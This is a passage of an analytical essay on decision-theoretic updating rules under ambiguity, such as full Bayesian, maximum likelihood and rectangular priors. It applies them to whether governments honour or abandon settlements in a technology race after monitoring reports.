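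A few theorists drop reduction instead. In their models, a government might value a settlement differently when a monitoring report is due, even if the report could not change the payoffs. Hanany and Klibanoff object that dropping reduction still cannot account for the typical choices in their two-stage urn if the party remains both consequentialist and dynamically consistent.

Hill's point about what a party expected to learn applies here too, since the government may have thought that the monitors might report nothing. He also proves that if a dynamically consistent party did expect exactly this news, its beliefs must be of the restricted kind that Epstein and Schneider describe. He concludes that a party with the typical urn preferences must have expected something else.

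That conclusion holds only if the party is already dynamically consistent. If a government knew exactly what the monitors would report, signed, and later changed its mind, it would have made that later choice at signing. Hill's explanation is harder to apply when a settlement schedules monitoring reports and specifies what they will reveal, because both sides know what news to expect.

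## Updating rules that look only at what is still possible

After the news, the government in the urn example judged its options only by what could still happen, using full Bayesian updating. Other rules also consider only what is still possible, but they differ in which priors a party keeps. No rule of this kind lets a party keep every plan, so the settlements a party abandons depend on the rule it uses.

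### Which priors to keep

After learning that an event E has occurred, a party that uses full Bayesian updating values an option f by its worst result over the whole updated set of priors C:

V_E(f) = min over p in C of Σ_{s in E} [p(s) / p(E)] · u(f(s))

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, worked out which preferences lead to this rule. Pires defends it by arguing that someone who judges options by their worst prior is cautious, and a cautious person will not reject a prior without being sure it is wrong. Pires admits that the rule can seem extreme, because the party keeps using priors under which the news was very unlikely.

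Maximum likelihood updating comes from *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), a later paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler. The party applies Bayes' rule only to this part of its set:

C*(E) = the priors p in C for which p(E) is highest

Classical statisticians do something similar when they choose the hypothesis that best predicts their data, and Gilboa and Schmeidler offer their theory as a possible foundation for that practice.

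Suleymanov (2021), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, gives an argument for favouring the priors that predicted the news. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions, and someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue. The experimenter draws a ball and says that it is not green. This suggests that the urn holds more blue balls than green, and therefore more than 30 blue balls, so a bet on blue now looks better than a bet on red. Dynamic consistency rules out this change in preference, because both bets pay nothing if the ball is green.

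The argument is weaker than it looks, because switching to blue makes sense only for someone who has no probabilities for the possible mixtures of blue and green. Someone who thought every mixture equally likely would also conclude that the urn probably holds more blue balls, but would still give the drawn ball an even chance of being red or blue. In Suleymanov's model, a person without such probabilities can seem neutral towards ambiguity beforehand, so a party might reverse its plan without ever having shown ambiguity aversion.

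Kovach objects to both rules with the example of a saver, Kate, who asks three experts whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. She then learns that it is not growing. The experts had given this outcome probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. Under full Bayesian updating she trusts all three as much as before, although the first did badly. Under maximum likelihood updating she trusts only the third, although the second did almost as well.

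Kovach's alternative is partial Bayesian updating, in which the party keeps a prior p if

p(E) ≥ ρ(E) · max over q in C of q(E)

The threshold ρ(E) ranges from 0, where the party keeps every prior, to 1, where it keeps only the most successful ones. With a threshold of 0.7, Kate would drop the first expert and keep the second. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had already used this formula with one threshold for all news. Kovach lets the threshold vary, so a party can draw stronger conclusions from a source it trusts.

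*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* takes a different route between the two extremes. Instead of cutting priors off below a threshold, the party shrinks its whole set towards the priors that predicted the news best:

C_α(E) = α · C*(E) + (1 − α) · C

Each new prior is a weighted average of a prior from C*(E), with weight α, and a prior from C. The party then applies Bayes' rule to each one. At α = 0 this is full Bayesian updating, and at α = 1 it is maximum likelihood updating. Because the set keeps its shape as it shrinks, the party may drop one prior and keep another that gave the news a lower probability, which cannot happen under Kovach's rule.

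A rule between full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating can produce a preference that neither of them produces. Kovach describes an urn for which both extreme rules make a person indifferent between red and blue once yellow is ruled out. Full Bayesian updating puts the chance of red between 1/4 and 3/4, and maximum likelihood updating puts it at 1/2. Under an intermediate rule with a threshold of 0.5, the range is 3/10 to 3/4, and the person strictly prefers red. Knowing what a government would do under both extremes is therefore not enough to predict what it would do under an intermediate rule.

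### The transfer settlement after the monitors' report

Under full Bayesian updating, the government withdrew from the transfer settlement after the monitors' report, because racing was then worth 4/9 and staying 3/7.

Under maximum likelihood updating, the government keeps only the prior under which the report was most likely. That prior gives the rival a 5/12 chance of getting ahead and the government a 1/3 chance. Once a stalemate is ruled out, the rival's chance of being ahead rises to 5/9, so staying is worth 5/9 and racing 4/9, and the government honours the settlement as it had planned.

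Gilboa and Schmeidler's rationale for maximum likelihood updating explains the difference. As Pires summarises it, a party using this rule ranks its options as though it would have received the best possible prize if the news had been different. Its choices reflect disappointment at having missed that prize. In this settlement, a good stalemate was the best possible prize, so the government ranks its options after the news as it did at signing.

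If a stalemate would have been bad, the same rule leads the government to abandon its plan to race and ask to join the settlement late. This fits Hanany and Klibanoff's observation that each of the established rules reverses at least one of the two choices in the urn example.

Under full Bayesian updating, racing beats staying by only 1/63, so a government that discards a few of its priors will stay. With relative maximum likelihood updating it stays if α is at least 0.1, and with Kovach's rule it stays if the threshold is at least 0.8.

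### A fixed share and a favourable test

With a fixed-share settlement, the results for the two rules are reversed. Suppose winning the race is worth 1, losing it is worth 0, and the settlement guarantees the party a share worth s. The party thinks its chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7. After signing, it will see the result of a test that compares the two sides' systems and correctly identifies the eventual winner 80% of the time, whichever side that is.

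If a prior gives the party a chance p of winning, a favourable result raises that chance to

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

The lowest prior, 0.3, rises to 0.632, and the highest, 0.7, rises to 0.903. Under full Bayesian updating the party keeps this whole range and values the race at its lowest point, 0.632. Under maximum likelihood updating it keeps only the prior of 0.7, because that prior made a favourable result most likely, and values the race at 0.903.

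Comparing two plans at signing shows what the party had planned. Always staying is worth s. Leaving only after a favourable result is worth 0.8p + (0.8 − 0.6p)s under a prior p. This value is lowest at p = 0.3, where it equals 0.24 + 0.62s, which is more than s only if s is below 0.632.

If the share is worth less than 0.632, the party therefore planned from the start to leave after a favourable result, and it does so under either rule, which is an incentive break. If the share is worth more than 0.903, the party planned to stay and does. Between these values, the party planned to stay, and only maximum likelihood updating makes it leave. With a share of 0.75, for example, the plan to leave was worth 0.705 at signing, less than the 0.75 from always staying. After a favourable result, a party that has discarded its lower priors values the race at 0.903 and leaves, contrary to its plan.

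On Forethought's logarithmic scale, where the whole prize is 10,000 units, a share worth 0.632 is about 340 units and a share worth 0.903 is about 4,100, so the shares at risk from this reversal are below half the prize. A party might accept such a share if it feared the race enough to settle for little, or if its rival had the stronger bargaining position.

The table compares the rules across the two settlements.

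| Updating rule | Transfer settlement after the monitors' report | Fixed share of 0.75 after a favourable test |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | Leaves: racing 4/9, staying 3/7 | Stays: racing 0.632, staying 0.75 |
| Maximum likelihood | Stays: racing 4/9, staying 5/9 | Leaves: racing 0.903, staying 0.75 |
| Relative maximum likelihood | Stays if α is at least 0.1 | Stays if α is at most 0.32 |
| Partial Bayesian | Stays if the threshold is at least 0.8 | Stays if the threshold is at most 0.74 |

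With relative maximum likelihood updating, a party whose α is between 0.1 and 0.32 would keep both settlements. With partial Bayesian updating, the party would not keep both under any single threshold, although it could use a different threshold for each kind of news. These limits depend on the payoffs, so the table is not a reason to expect one intermediate rule to produce more durable settlements than another.

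Maximum likelihood updating can also make an ambiguity-averse party bolder than one that doesn't mind ambiguity. *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating* (Heyen, 2017) shows this with two urns, each containing one black ball, one white ball and a third that is either black or white. A fair coin decided the third ball's colour in the first urn, and nobody knows how it was chosen in the second. Before any draw, an ambiguity-averse person values a bet on black at 1/2 for the first urn and 1/3 for the second.

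The person then sees one black ball drawn from each urn and put back. For the first urn, the chance that the next ball is black rises to 5/9. For the second, Heyen uses a version of the rule that keeps every prior that predicted the draw at least 80% as well as the best one did, and the bet is now worth at least 7/12. The person now prefers the urn whose make-up is more uncertain, despite having seen the same evidence from both.

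Heyen stresses that the switch breaks no plan, because his model keeps choices consistent over time. He blames the rule for selecting extreme priors. In the fixed-share example, the same selection does break a plan. Before the test, a party that gives itself an even chance values the race at 0.5, and the ambiguity-averse party values it at 0.3. After one favourable result, the first party values it at 0.8 and the ambiguity-averse party at 0.903.

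### Why full Bayesian updating keeps the plan to honour a fixed share

The fixed-share result does not depend on the numbers in the example. Under full Bayesian updating, no news can make a party leave a fixed-share settlement if it planned to stay.

Let E be the news, and let x(p) be the value of leaving after E under prior p. Suppose the party updates every prior and now wants to leave. Then m, the lowest x(p) across its set of priors, must be greater than s, so x(p) is greater than s for every prior.

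Now go back to the day of signing and consider the plan to leave after E and stay otherwise. Under a prior p it is worth

p(E) · x(p) + (1 − p(E)) · s = s + p(E) · (x(p) − s)

Since x(p) is at least m, this is more than s under every prior. If the lowest probability that any prior gives to E is e > 0, the plan's worst case is at least s + e(m − s), which is more than s. So at signing the party already preferred leaving after E to always staying. A party that preferred always staying at signing therefore cannot want to leave once E occurs.

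Leaving can mean racing at once or waiting for another report before deciding, because the argument uses only the value of the alternative under each prior. E can also stand for a series of reports. The proof assumes that the party foresaw the news and that its old and new preferences use the same utilities.

If the worst case of leaving is better than s, every prior favours leaving, provided the share s is fixed. In the transfer settlement, racing has the better worst case after the monitors' report, 4/9 against 3/7 for staying, but the two figures come from different priors. The prior that makes racing worth 4/9 makes staying worth 5/9. Some of the government's priors therefore favour staying even though its worst-case comparison favours leaving, so it need not have planned to leave.

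For this step, the settlement only has to pay the same in every state still possible after the news, and can pay something else in the others. The reverse guarantee, that a party carries out its plan to leave, needs the same payment in every state. Suppose the settlement pays 0.7 after a favourable test and 1 after an unfavourable one. At signing, leaving after a favourable result has a worst case of 0.86, while always staying has a worst case of 0.81, so the party plans to leave. After the favourable result, it values the race at 0.632 and stays for 0.7. This is also a reversal, but it helps the settlement survive.

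Pires identifies the rule with an axiom about sure payments. If a person who learns E is indifferent between an option and a sure amount, then before the news they should be indifferent between that amount and a version of the option that pays the same amount outside E. Suppose every prior gives E a positive probability, and a party uses maxmin expected utility before and after the news and ignores outcomes the news has ruled out. That party satisfies the axiom only if it updates every prior.

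Kovach's rules satisfy a weaker condition that covers only plans to give up a sure thing. If a party strictly prefers, at signing, to leave a fixed share after particular news, it will leave under any of these rules, including maximum likelihood updating. Discarding priors can therefore cause a party to leave a fixed share when it hadn't planned to, but cannot cause it to stay when it had planned to leave.

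The guarantee also requires the party to be sure of receiving its share. If it doubts whether the rival will deliver it and cannot put a probability on that, staying becomes an ambiguous option like the transfer settlement. A share measured in units may also lose value if the rival can use its own part to become dominant. Both problems are independent of the updating rule, but either can remove the condition the proof depends on.

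### How many favourable tests break an even split

On Forethought's scale, an even split is worth 0.925 of a certain victory, so one favourable test is not enough to make any party abandon the split. Each further favourable result multiplies the odds of winning by four. The table shows the value each party puts on the race as results accumulate.

| Favourable tests | Expected utility, starting at 0.5 | Full Bayesian updating | Maximum likelihood updating |
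|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.632 | 0.903 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.873 | 0.974 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.993 |

An expected-utility party and an ambiguity-averse party that uses maximum likelihood updating both leave after two favourable tests. A party that uses full Bayesian updating leaves after three.

Of the two parties that leave after the second test, the expected-utility party had always planned to do so unless something stopped it. The other had planned to stay, because its lowest prior gives it a chance of only 0.873 after two favourable results, which is less than the even split is worth. Its departure is therefore a preference reversal. The full Bayesian party leaves after the third test as planned, so the settlement again ends in an incentive break.

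The order of the results can also matter. Kovach shows that early news can have a lasting influence on a party that discards priors, because the party cannot return to a discarded prior even if later news supports that prior. Full Bayesian updating is the only rule in the family he studies that is guaranteed to avoid this.

Suppose one test is favourable and another is not. The two results cancel, so under full Bayesian updating the party returns to its original range of 0.3 to 0.7. A party that discards priors for good after each result ends up at 0.7 if the favourable result came first and at 0.3 if it came second. If both results arrive together, every prior gives them the same probability, so the party keeps the whole range. With a fixed share worth 0.5, it would leave if the favourable result came first and stay otherwise. A monitoring body that decides when to release its results could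 therefore affect whether such a party stays, without changing the results.

### Why ambiguity protects a fixed share

The value of a fixed share never depends on unknown odds. A transfer settlement has this advantage over the race only while the party's uncertain prospects offset each other, and in the urn example the monitors' report ended that offset. Full Bayesian updating therefore leads a party to keep a fixed-share settlement but not a transfer settlement.

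The wider the range, the longer the protection lasts. Under full Bayesian updating, a party that thinks its chance of winning is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 needs four favourable tests before it will leave an even split. If the range runs from 0 to 1, it never leaves, because a prior of 0 stays at 0 after any number of favourable tests, so the worst case of racing is always 0.

If the same party used maximum likelihood updating, it would become certain of victory after one favourable test, because the prior of 1 predicted that result best. It would then leave any settlement that gave it less than the whole prize. Neither response seems sensible. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, points out that both rules have trouble with complete ignorance and proposes a rule that avoids this problem. Under his rule, which includes both as special cases, a party that receives news keeps the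 beliefs in which it has more confidence and gives up those in which it has less.

Ambiguity lowers the value of the race, so news that removes ambiguity can end a settlement even if it favours neither side. Suppose a party using full Bayesian updating has seen two favourable tests. It now puts its chance of winning between 0.873 and 0.974, and it stays in an even split worth 0.925 because that is more than its worst case in the race. Inspectors then establish that the race started at exactly even odds. These odds are the middle of the party's original range, but knowing them raises its worst case to 0.941, so the party leaves.

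The proof above shows that the party had already planned to leave if it learned this, so its departure is an incentive break. Under maximum likelihood updating, the inspectors are unnecessary because the party removes the ambiguity itself by dropping the priors that held it back. It leaves after the second test, when a chance as low as 0.873 is still consistent with the evidence.

The protection also weakens if a party departs only slightly from full Bayesian updating. With α = 0.1, the smallest value that preserves the transfer settlement in the urn example, a favourable test would make the party leave any fixed share worth less than 0.673, compared with 0.632 under full Bayesian updating. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* reports a more extreme case from the theory of persuasion, where a sender can profit from deliberately ambiguous messages if the receiver keeps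 every prior. The gain from one published scheme disappears as soon as the receiver discards any priors, although a different scheme, in which each message has the same probability under every prior, keeps its gain. The effect on settlements is more gradual. An even split survives one favourable test whatever the value of α, and the extra test that a full Bayesian party takes before leaving disappears only when α is above roughly 0.34.

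### Starting the assessment again

So far, each party has carried its original priors forward, whether it kept all of them or only some. An organisation may instead form a fresh estimate from the latest data and put a new margin of uncertainty around it. Yan (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, shows that this can reverse a plan even if the organisation applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout.

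Yan's example starts with the same range as the fixed-share settlement, 0.3 to 0.7, around a central estimate of 0.5. A favourable result from a signal that is right 80% of the time then raises the central estimate to 0.8, and updating every prior gives the range 0.632 to 0.903. Suppose the decision-maker instead rebuilds the range from the new estimate and gets 0.7 to 0.9.

The decision-maker chooses between a safe payoff of 0.3 and a risky option that yields 1 if things go well and −1 if they go badly. Under the inherited range, the risky option is worth 0.632 − 0.368, or about 0.263, so the safe option is better. Under the rebuilt range, the risky option is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it is better. The decision-maker, who had planned to choose the safe option after a favourable signal, now chooses the risky one.

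If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the safe payoff corresponds to a fixed share of 0.65. Any share between 0.632 and 0.7 would produce the same reversal. The proof for full Bayesian updating does not apply, because the rebuilt range leaves out the lowest of the updated original priors, which was the reason for planning to stay.

An intelligence agency could easily update this way. Suppose it advises a government that has signed a fixed-share settlement, and each year it writes a new assessment of the race instead of revising the previous one. Its analysts estimate from the latest evidence that the chance of winning is 0.8 and add their usual margin of ten percentage points, which gives a range of 0.7 to 0.9. The estimate may be reasonable, but the range no longer reflects the doubt that led ministers to sign, when they thought the chance might be as low as 0.3. If their share is worth 0.65,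 they leave the settlement against their earlier plan, even though the agency has made no mistake in probability.

The government may leave sooner or stay longer as a result. After two favourable tests, the agency's central estimate would be 0.941. If the agency now reported a margin of one percentage point, the range would start at 0.931, and the government would leave an even split one test earlier than under full Bayesian updating. With a margin of ten points, the range would start at only 0.885 even after the third test, and the government would stay when it had planned to leave.

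Yan's analysis also shows when rebuilding the range is harmless. On the log-odds scale, where a chance p becomes the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), a favourable test adds about 1.39 to every prior, so the range moves up without changing its width. The original range and the one that full Bayesian updating produces are both 1.69 wide on this scale, but the rebuilt range of 0.7 to 0.9 is only 1.35 wide. If the agency puts a symmetric margin in log-odds around its central estimate, the new range will match the inherited one after every possible piece of evidence only if that margin never changes.

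This condition is awkward for an agency because people expect its margin of uncertainty to shrink as it collects more data. Yan's result is that shrinking the margin amounts to changing the standard by which the earlier plan was judged, and a government that does this should expect some of its plans to change as well. Yan doesn't argue that the margin should stay wide.

Epstein and Schneider's proposed restriction on the set of priors would not solve the problem. It makes a party's plans consistent as long as the party keeps using the same set, but Yan shows that it cannot prevent a reversal when the party adopts a new one. A government whose beliefs were consistent when it signed could therefore still abandon its plan after the next assessment.

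## Updating rules and methods that keep the original plan

Under full Bayesian updating, the government in the urn example signs the transfer settlement for its known 2/3 chance of a good result, then leaves when the monitors report that one side is ahead. To avoid this, it could start with different beliefs, update its beliefs differently, or expect to change its mind and plan for that. All three stop the government from abandoning its own plan, but some do so by stopping it from signing.

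### Beliefs built stage by stage

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, build a party's set of priors in the order in which it will receive news. The government will first learn whether either side has got ahead. Its original priors give that a chance m between 7/12 and 3/4. If one side is ahead, the chance q that it is the government lies between 4/9 and 4/7. The new set contains every combination of an m and a q from these ranges:

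chance that the government is ahead = m × q

chance that the rival is ahead = m × (1 − q)

chance of a stalemate = 1 − m

A set of priors is rectangular if it contains all such combinations. The original set is not rectangular, because m and q both depend on a single unknown number, the rival's chance of getting ahead. If that chance was 5/12, then m was 3/4 and q was 4/9, and if it was 1/4, then m was 7/12 and q was 4/7. The rectangular set also includes a prior with m at 3/4 and q at 4/7, the worst combination for the settlement.

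If a stalemate would be good, the settlement ends badly only if the government is ahead, so its worst-case value at signing is 1 − 3/4 × 4/7 = 4/7. Racing ends badly only if the rival is ahead, so its worst-case value is 1 − 3/4 × 5/9 = 7/12. Racing is better by 1/84, so the government never signs. After the monitors' report, it values racing at 4/9 and staying at 3/7, as it did with its original beliefs. But it now ranks them the same way at signing, so it never makes the plan that it would have broken.

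Epstein and Schneider consider a party that uses maxmin expected utility at every stage and ignores outcomes that the news has ruled out. They prove that such a party is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it applies Bayes' rule to each of them. Dynamic consistency here means that if one plan will look at least as good as another whatever news comes next, it must look at least as good today. The party can choose any range of beliefs for each single stage, but those ranges then determine the whole set of priors.

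The government could not solve the problem by discarding priors before signing. Any two of its original priors differ in both m and q, so combining the m of one with the q of the other produces a prior outside the set. Every rectangular subset of the original set therefore contains only one prior, and a government with a single prior is not ambiguity-averse.

Some of the added priors contradict what the government knows. It put its own chance of getting ahead at exactly 1/3, but in the rectangular set that chance ranges from 7/27 to 3/7. It would now turn down the settlement for a guaranteed 0.6, although the settlement is worth 2/3 under every prior it started with. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* describes the general problem. Dynamic consistency requires a rectangular set, so a party may have to use priors that the available information excludes.

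*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) treats the priors as a board of experts. To make the board consistent, it adds imaginary experts who combine one member's estimate of how likely the news is with another member's interpretation of it. In the paper's example, the experts agree on a 1/3 chance that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is low, but they know nothing about how the other 2/3 divides between medium and high. A policy that works at medium or high sensitivity therefore has a known 2/3 chance of success. The board will later learn whether sensitivity is high. The enlarged board includes an expert who is certain that sensitivity is low, so the policy's worst case falls from 2/3 to 0. The board now prefers a policy that works only at low sensitivity, although all the original experts ranked it lower.

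Bastianello and colleagues accept this reversal as the effect of the ambiguity that the later report adds. They quote an opposing view from Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who find dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect.

Epstein and Schneider separate the probabilities that a party considers possible from the set of priors that represents its preferences. That set, which can be larger, also reflects the party's reasoning, including working backwards from its later choices. A government can therefore use the larger set and still believe that its chance of getting ahead is 1/3. This answers the complaint that its beliefs are false, but not that it chooses poorly. Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency is problematic in Ellsberg's urn.

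They find rectangular sets more natural when a party's knowledge comes in steps. Suppose one of two sides gains ground each year, and the government thinks its own chance of gaining is between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever happened the year before. Its set is rectangular from the start. It would value a deal that pays 1 if the two sides are level after two years at 0.4, because in the worst case whoever gains in the first year has a 0.6 chance of gaining again. A government that expected the same unknown chance, within that range, to apply in both years would value the deal at 0.48, but its set would not be rectangular.

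Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the party will learn first. If the monitors first told the government whether it was itself ahead, its original set would already be rectangular, because the chance that it is ahead is known to be 1/3. A binding settlement would keep its value of 2/3, and the only remaining danger would be an incentive break.

The rival could also solve the problem by paying the government to stay. If it added slightly more than 1/63 to the government's payoff for staying after the original report, whichever side was ahead, the government with rectangular beliefs would prefer the settlement both at signing and after the report.

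### Keeping the priors that support the choice

Hanany and Klibanoff leave the government's beliefs at signing alone and change what it does with them after the news. The party starts by identifying the priors that support its choice. Under these priors, the chosen plan g is at least as good as every available alternative that gives the same results if the news E does not occur. Call this group of priors Q. The most cautious of their rules keeps a prior p if

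EU_p(g | E) ≥ min over q in Q of EU_q(g | E)

where EU_p(g | E) is the expected utility of g after applying Bayes' rule to p.

The government that expected a good stalemate chose the settlement. The priors that support this choice make the rival at least as likely as the government to get ahead. Updating these priors on the report puts the government's chance of being the side ahead between 4/9 and 1/2. Staying in the settlement is worth 1/2 and racing is worth 4/9, so the government honours the settlement.

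If the government had expected a bad stalemate, it would have chosen to race, and the priors supporting that choice put its chance of being ahead between 1/2 and 4/7. It would then value racing at 1/2 and the settlement at 3/7, so it would keep racing. Its beliefs therefore depend on its earlier choice, even when its information is the same.

So far, the same prior could work in both cases, because a government that puts its chance of being ahead at exactly 1/2 is indifferent. Once the fixed share worth 19/36 is also on offer, no single prior works in both. A government that signed the transfer settlement can then keep only priors that put its chance of being ahead at 17/36 or less, while one that chose to race can keep only priors that put it at 19/36 or more.

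Which priors a government can keep also depends on the options it turned down. Suppose two governments sign the transfer settlement expecting a good stalemate, but only one was also offered the fixed share. The government without that offer can keep every prior that puts its chance of being ahead at 1/2 or less. The other has to drop the priors between 17/36 and 1/2. If it kept them, staying would be worth only 1/2, and it would regret refusing the fixed share. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that any dynamically consistent rule that preserves maxmin preferences must depend on the options that were available. A rival trying to predict whether such a government will stay would need to know which alternatives it had considered.

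The most cautious rule keeps as many priors as consistency allows, which often leaves the chosen plan only just as good as the best alternative. With the fixed share available, staying is worth 19/36 after the report, the same as the fixed share, although the transfer settlement was better at signing. The government could then leave the settlement for a tempting option it hadn't foreseen. It could discard more priors to make staying strictly better, but Hanany and Klibanoff show that no rule of this kind can guarantee in every problem that a strict preference at signing stays strict.

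No such rule can always preserve a party's whole ranking of its options. If the transfer settlement collapsed for some other reason, the government might not choose the option it originally ranked second.

When a party's set of priors is rectangular, Hanany and Klibanoff's most cautious rule is the same as full Bayesian updating. Their method therefore extends Epstein and Schneider's result to news for which the set is not rectangular.

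### The same idea in the smooth model

In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) apply their approach to several other models, including the smooth ambiguity model. A party in this model assigns a probability μ(p) to each prior p and values an option by the μ-weighted average of φ(EU_p), where EU_p is the option's expected utility under p. The function φ is concave, so the party dislikes options whose expected utility varies a lot between priors.

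Their numerical example also fits the transfer settlement. Suppose the government's own chance of getting ahead is 1/3 and its rival's is either 2/9 or 4/9, with equal probability. With φ(x) = −e^(−x) and a good stalemate, the government at signing values the settlement as much as a guaranteed 0.667 and racing as much as a guaranteed 0.661.

After the monitors' report, Bayes' rule lowers the weight on the weaker rival (2/9) from 0.5 to 0.417. With these weights racing beats staying by less than 0.0001, but that is enough to reverse the plan. Hanany and Klibanoff's smooth rule adjusts the weights according to the original choice g:

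new weight of p ∝ μ(p) · p(E) · φ′(EU_p(g)) / φ′(EU_p(g | E))

The first two factors are Bayes' rule, and φ′ is the slope of φ. For a government that signed, the weight on the weaker rival falls further, to 0.376. Staying is then worth 0.504 and racing 0.490, so the government stays. For a government that chose to race because a stalemate would be bad, the weight is 0.459. The smooth rule gives the same final result regardless of the order in which the news arrives, unlike the rules that permanently discard priors.

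Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, who developed the smooth model, published a recursive version in 2009. Like Epstein and Schneider's model, it works backwards from the last stage, so at signing the party evaluates an option by the value it will place on that option after the news. In this example, the government will prefer racing by a tiny margin after the report, so it also prefers racing on the day of signing and does not sign.

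### Staying because of something that can no longer happen

Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the government's decision to stay depends on a stalemate that can no longer happen, which may seem absurd to a minister who has just read the monitors' report.

Mark Machina replied to this kind of objection in a 1989 paper on choice without expected utility. His example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright, so she tosses one. The losing child points out that she still prefers a coin toss to giving the treat to his sister, and he asks for another. She refuses because he has already had his chance. On Machina's view, people whose original preferences did not treat each outcome separately have no reason to start doing so when one of the outcomes drops out, because they have already borne the risk of it.

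Machina and Schmeidler turned this view into a rule in 1992. After the news, the party fills in each remaining option with what its original plan would have yielded if the news had been different. It then ranks the completed options as it would have at signing. In the transfer settlement, the government again compares 2/3 for staying with 7/12 for racing, so it stays.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for AI agents, uses a similar update for sets of priors. For each prior, the agent keeps the probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible and adds a constant, the expected utility from the branches that did not occur. Without the constant, staying does worst under the prior that gives the rival a 1/4 chance, but that prior also has the largest constant, 5/12, because it makes a stalemate most likely. The total for staying is 2/3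 under every prior, so the hedge that made the settlement attractive is still there after the report. The agent then rescales all the values, which does not change their order.

With these constants, the agent no longer has ordinary maxmin preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff make a similar criticism of Machina and Schmeidler's rule in other models. They argue that if a model's properties are appealing before the news, a party's preferences should still have them afterwards. Infra-Bayesianism avoids the problem by allowing such constants in an agent's beliefs from the start.

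Edward McClennen gave a different defence of keeping to a plan in his 1990 book on dynamic choice. His resolute chooser carries out the original plan even if some of its preferences now favour abandoning it. Hanany and Klibanoff note that he does not specify how the chooser manages this, and they present their own rules as one way to do it. On Machina's account, the government prefers to stay after the report, while on McClennen's it may have to resist a preference for racing.

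Machina's example supports a settlement less well than it first appears to. The mother keeps to the result out of fairness to the children, but the government owes nothing to a stalemate that did not happen. The practical argument is stronger, because a party that ignores its earlier plan can end up worse off in every possible outcome, as the two fees in the urn example showed. Hanany and Klibanoff also point out that a party choosing an updating rule in advance would choose a dynamically consistent one, since no other rule does better by the party's own standards at signing.

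This argument concerns what a government should do and does not require it to change its forecasts. An intelligence agency should not revise its estimate of who is ahead because ministers once refused a fixed share. Hanany and Klibanoff describe dynamic consistency, from a psychological point of view, as a form of rationalisation, in which people adopt beliefs that support their earlier choices. The beliefs their rule produces are better used to guide the decision than to describe the evidence.

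### Planning around a change of mind

The government could instead accept that its preferences will change. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied people whose tastes change over time in a setting without ambiguity. He argued that someone who foresees this change can precommit, arranging today for their later self to do what seems best today. If that is impossible, they can use consistent planning.

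Strotz treated a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", which is almost literally true of a government, since its members change. Siniscalchi applies consistent planning to ambiguity without assuming multiple selves. In his account, a party has preferences over decision problems, including ones where it will be free to change its mind later.

In the transfer settlement with a good stalemate, a government using full Bayesian updating foresees that it will leave after the monitors' report. Signing without a binding commitment therefore gives it the same results as never signing. It values those results at 7/12 and a binding settlement at 2/3, so it would give up as much as the difference, 1/12, for a device that stopped it from leaving.

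A small deposit would be enough to keep the government from leaving. After the report, racing is better than staying by only 1/63, so the government could deposit something worth slightly more than that and forfeit it if it left. The deposit can be this small because of the numbers in this example. But the government would volunteer for it, because at signing it wants to stay, and staying would return the deposit. This differs from the penalty needed to hold the leader in Forethought's example, which the leader would not volunteer for.

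Siniscalchi's approach also suggests a way to tell the two kinds of break apart before either occurs. At signing, a government that foresees a reversal prefers a settlement that forces it to stay over one that leaves it free, which shows that it would rather not race after the report. It is indifferent between the settlement that leaves it free and one that forces it to race, which shows that it expects to race if it is free to. In Forethought's example, by contrast, neither side gains by binding only itself. A government that asks for restrictions on its own conduct that its rival has not requested may therefore fear a preference reversal. The test works only if the rival has already agreed to sign, because governments also accept restrictions to reassure each other.

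Consistent planning treats the later preferences as a fixed constraint. Hanany and Klibanoff describe a proposal by Jaffray (1999) that instead seeks a compromise plan that is not too bad by either the earlier or the later preferences. Here the compromise would favour staying, because the government at signing loses 1/12 if it later leaves, while the government after the report loses only 1/63 by staying.

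Foresight helps only if the government predicts its own updating correctly. If it expected its intelligence agency to use full Bayesian updating but the agency rebuilt its estimates from scratch each year, the government might buy a device it didn't need or fail to buy one it did.

### Plans to race

None of these methods favours settlements as such. The table compares what the government does in the urn example when a stalemate would be good and when it would be bad.

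| Method | Good stalemate | Bad stalemate |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular set of priors | Never signs: settlement 4/7, racing 7/12 | Never signs: settlement 1/4, racing 7/27 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff's 2007 rules | Signs and stays | Never signs, and keeps racing after the report |
| Consistent planning without a binding device | Gains nothing by signing, and races after the report | Never signs, and keeps racing after the report |
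| Consistent planning with a binding device | Signs, binds itself and stays | Has no use for the device, and races |

If a stalemate would be bad, the government races under all four methods. A rival that wants a settlement would be better off if the government used maximum likelihood updating and broke this plan.

Consistency can also end a settlement that an inconsistent party would have kept. In the earlier example, the settlement paid 0.7 after a favourable test and 1 after an unfavourable one, and a party using full Bayesian updating kept it despite having planned to leave. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's most cautious rule, the party would retain only the priors that gave it at least a 0.7 chance of winning after the favourable test, which are those that started at about 0.37 or higher. These priors support its plan to leave, so it could carry out that plan.

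A dynamically consistent updating rule also would not prevent any incentive break, including the leader's in Forethought's example, because the party would carry out its plan to leave. Consistent planning would not help either, since the party does not expect to change its mind.

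## News of unknown reliability and the refusal to be informed

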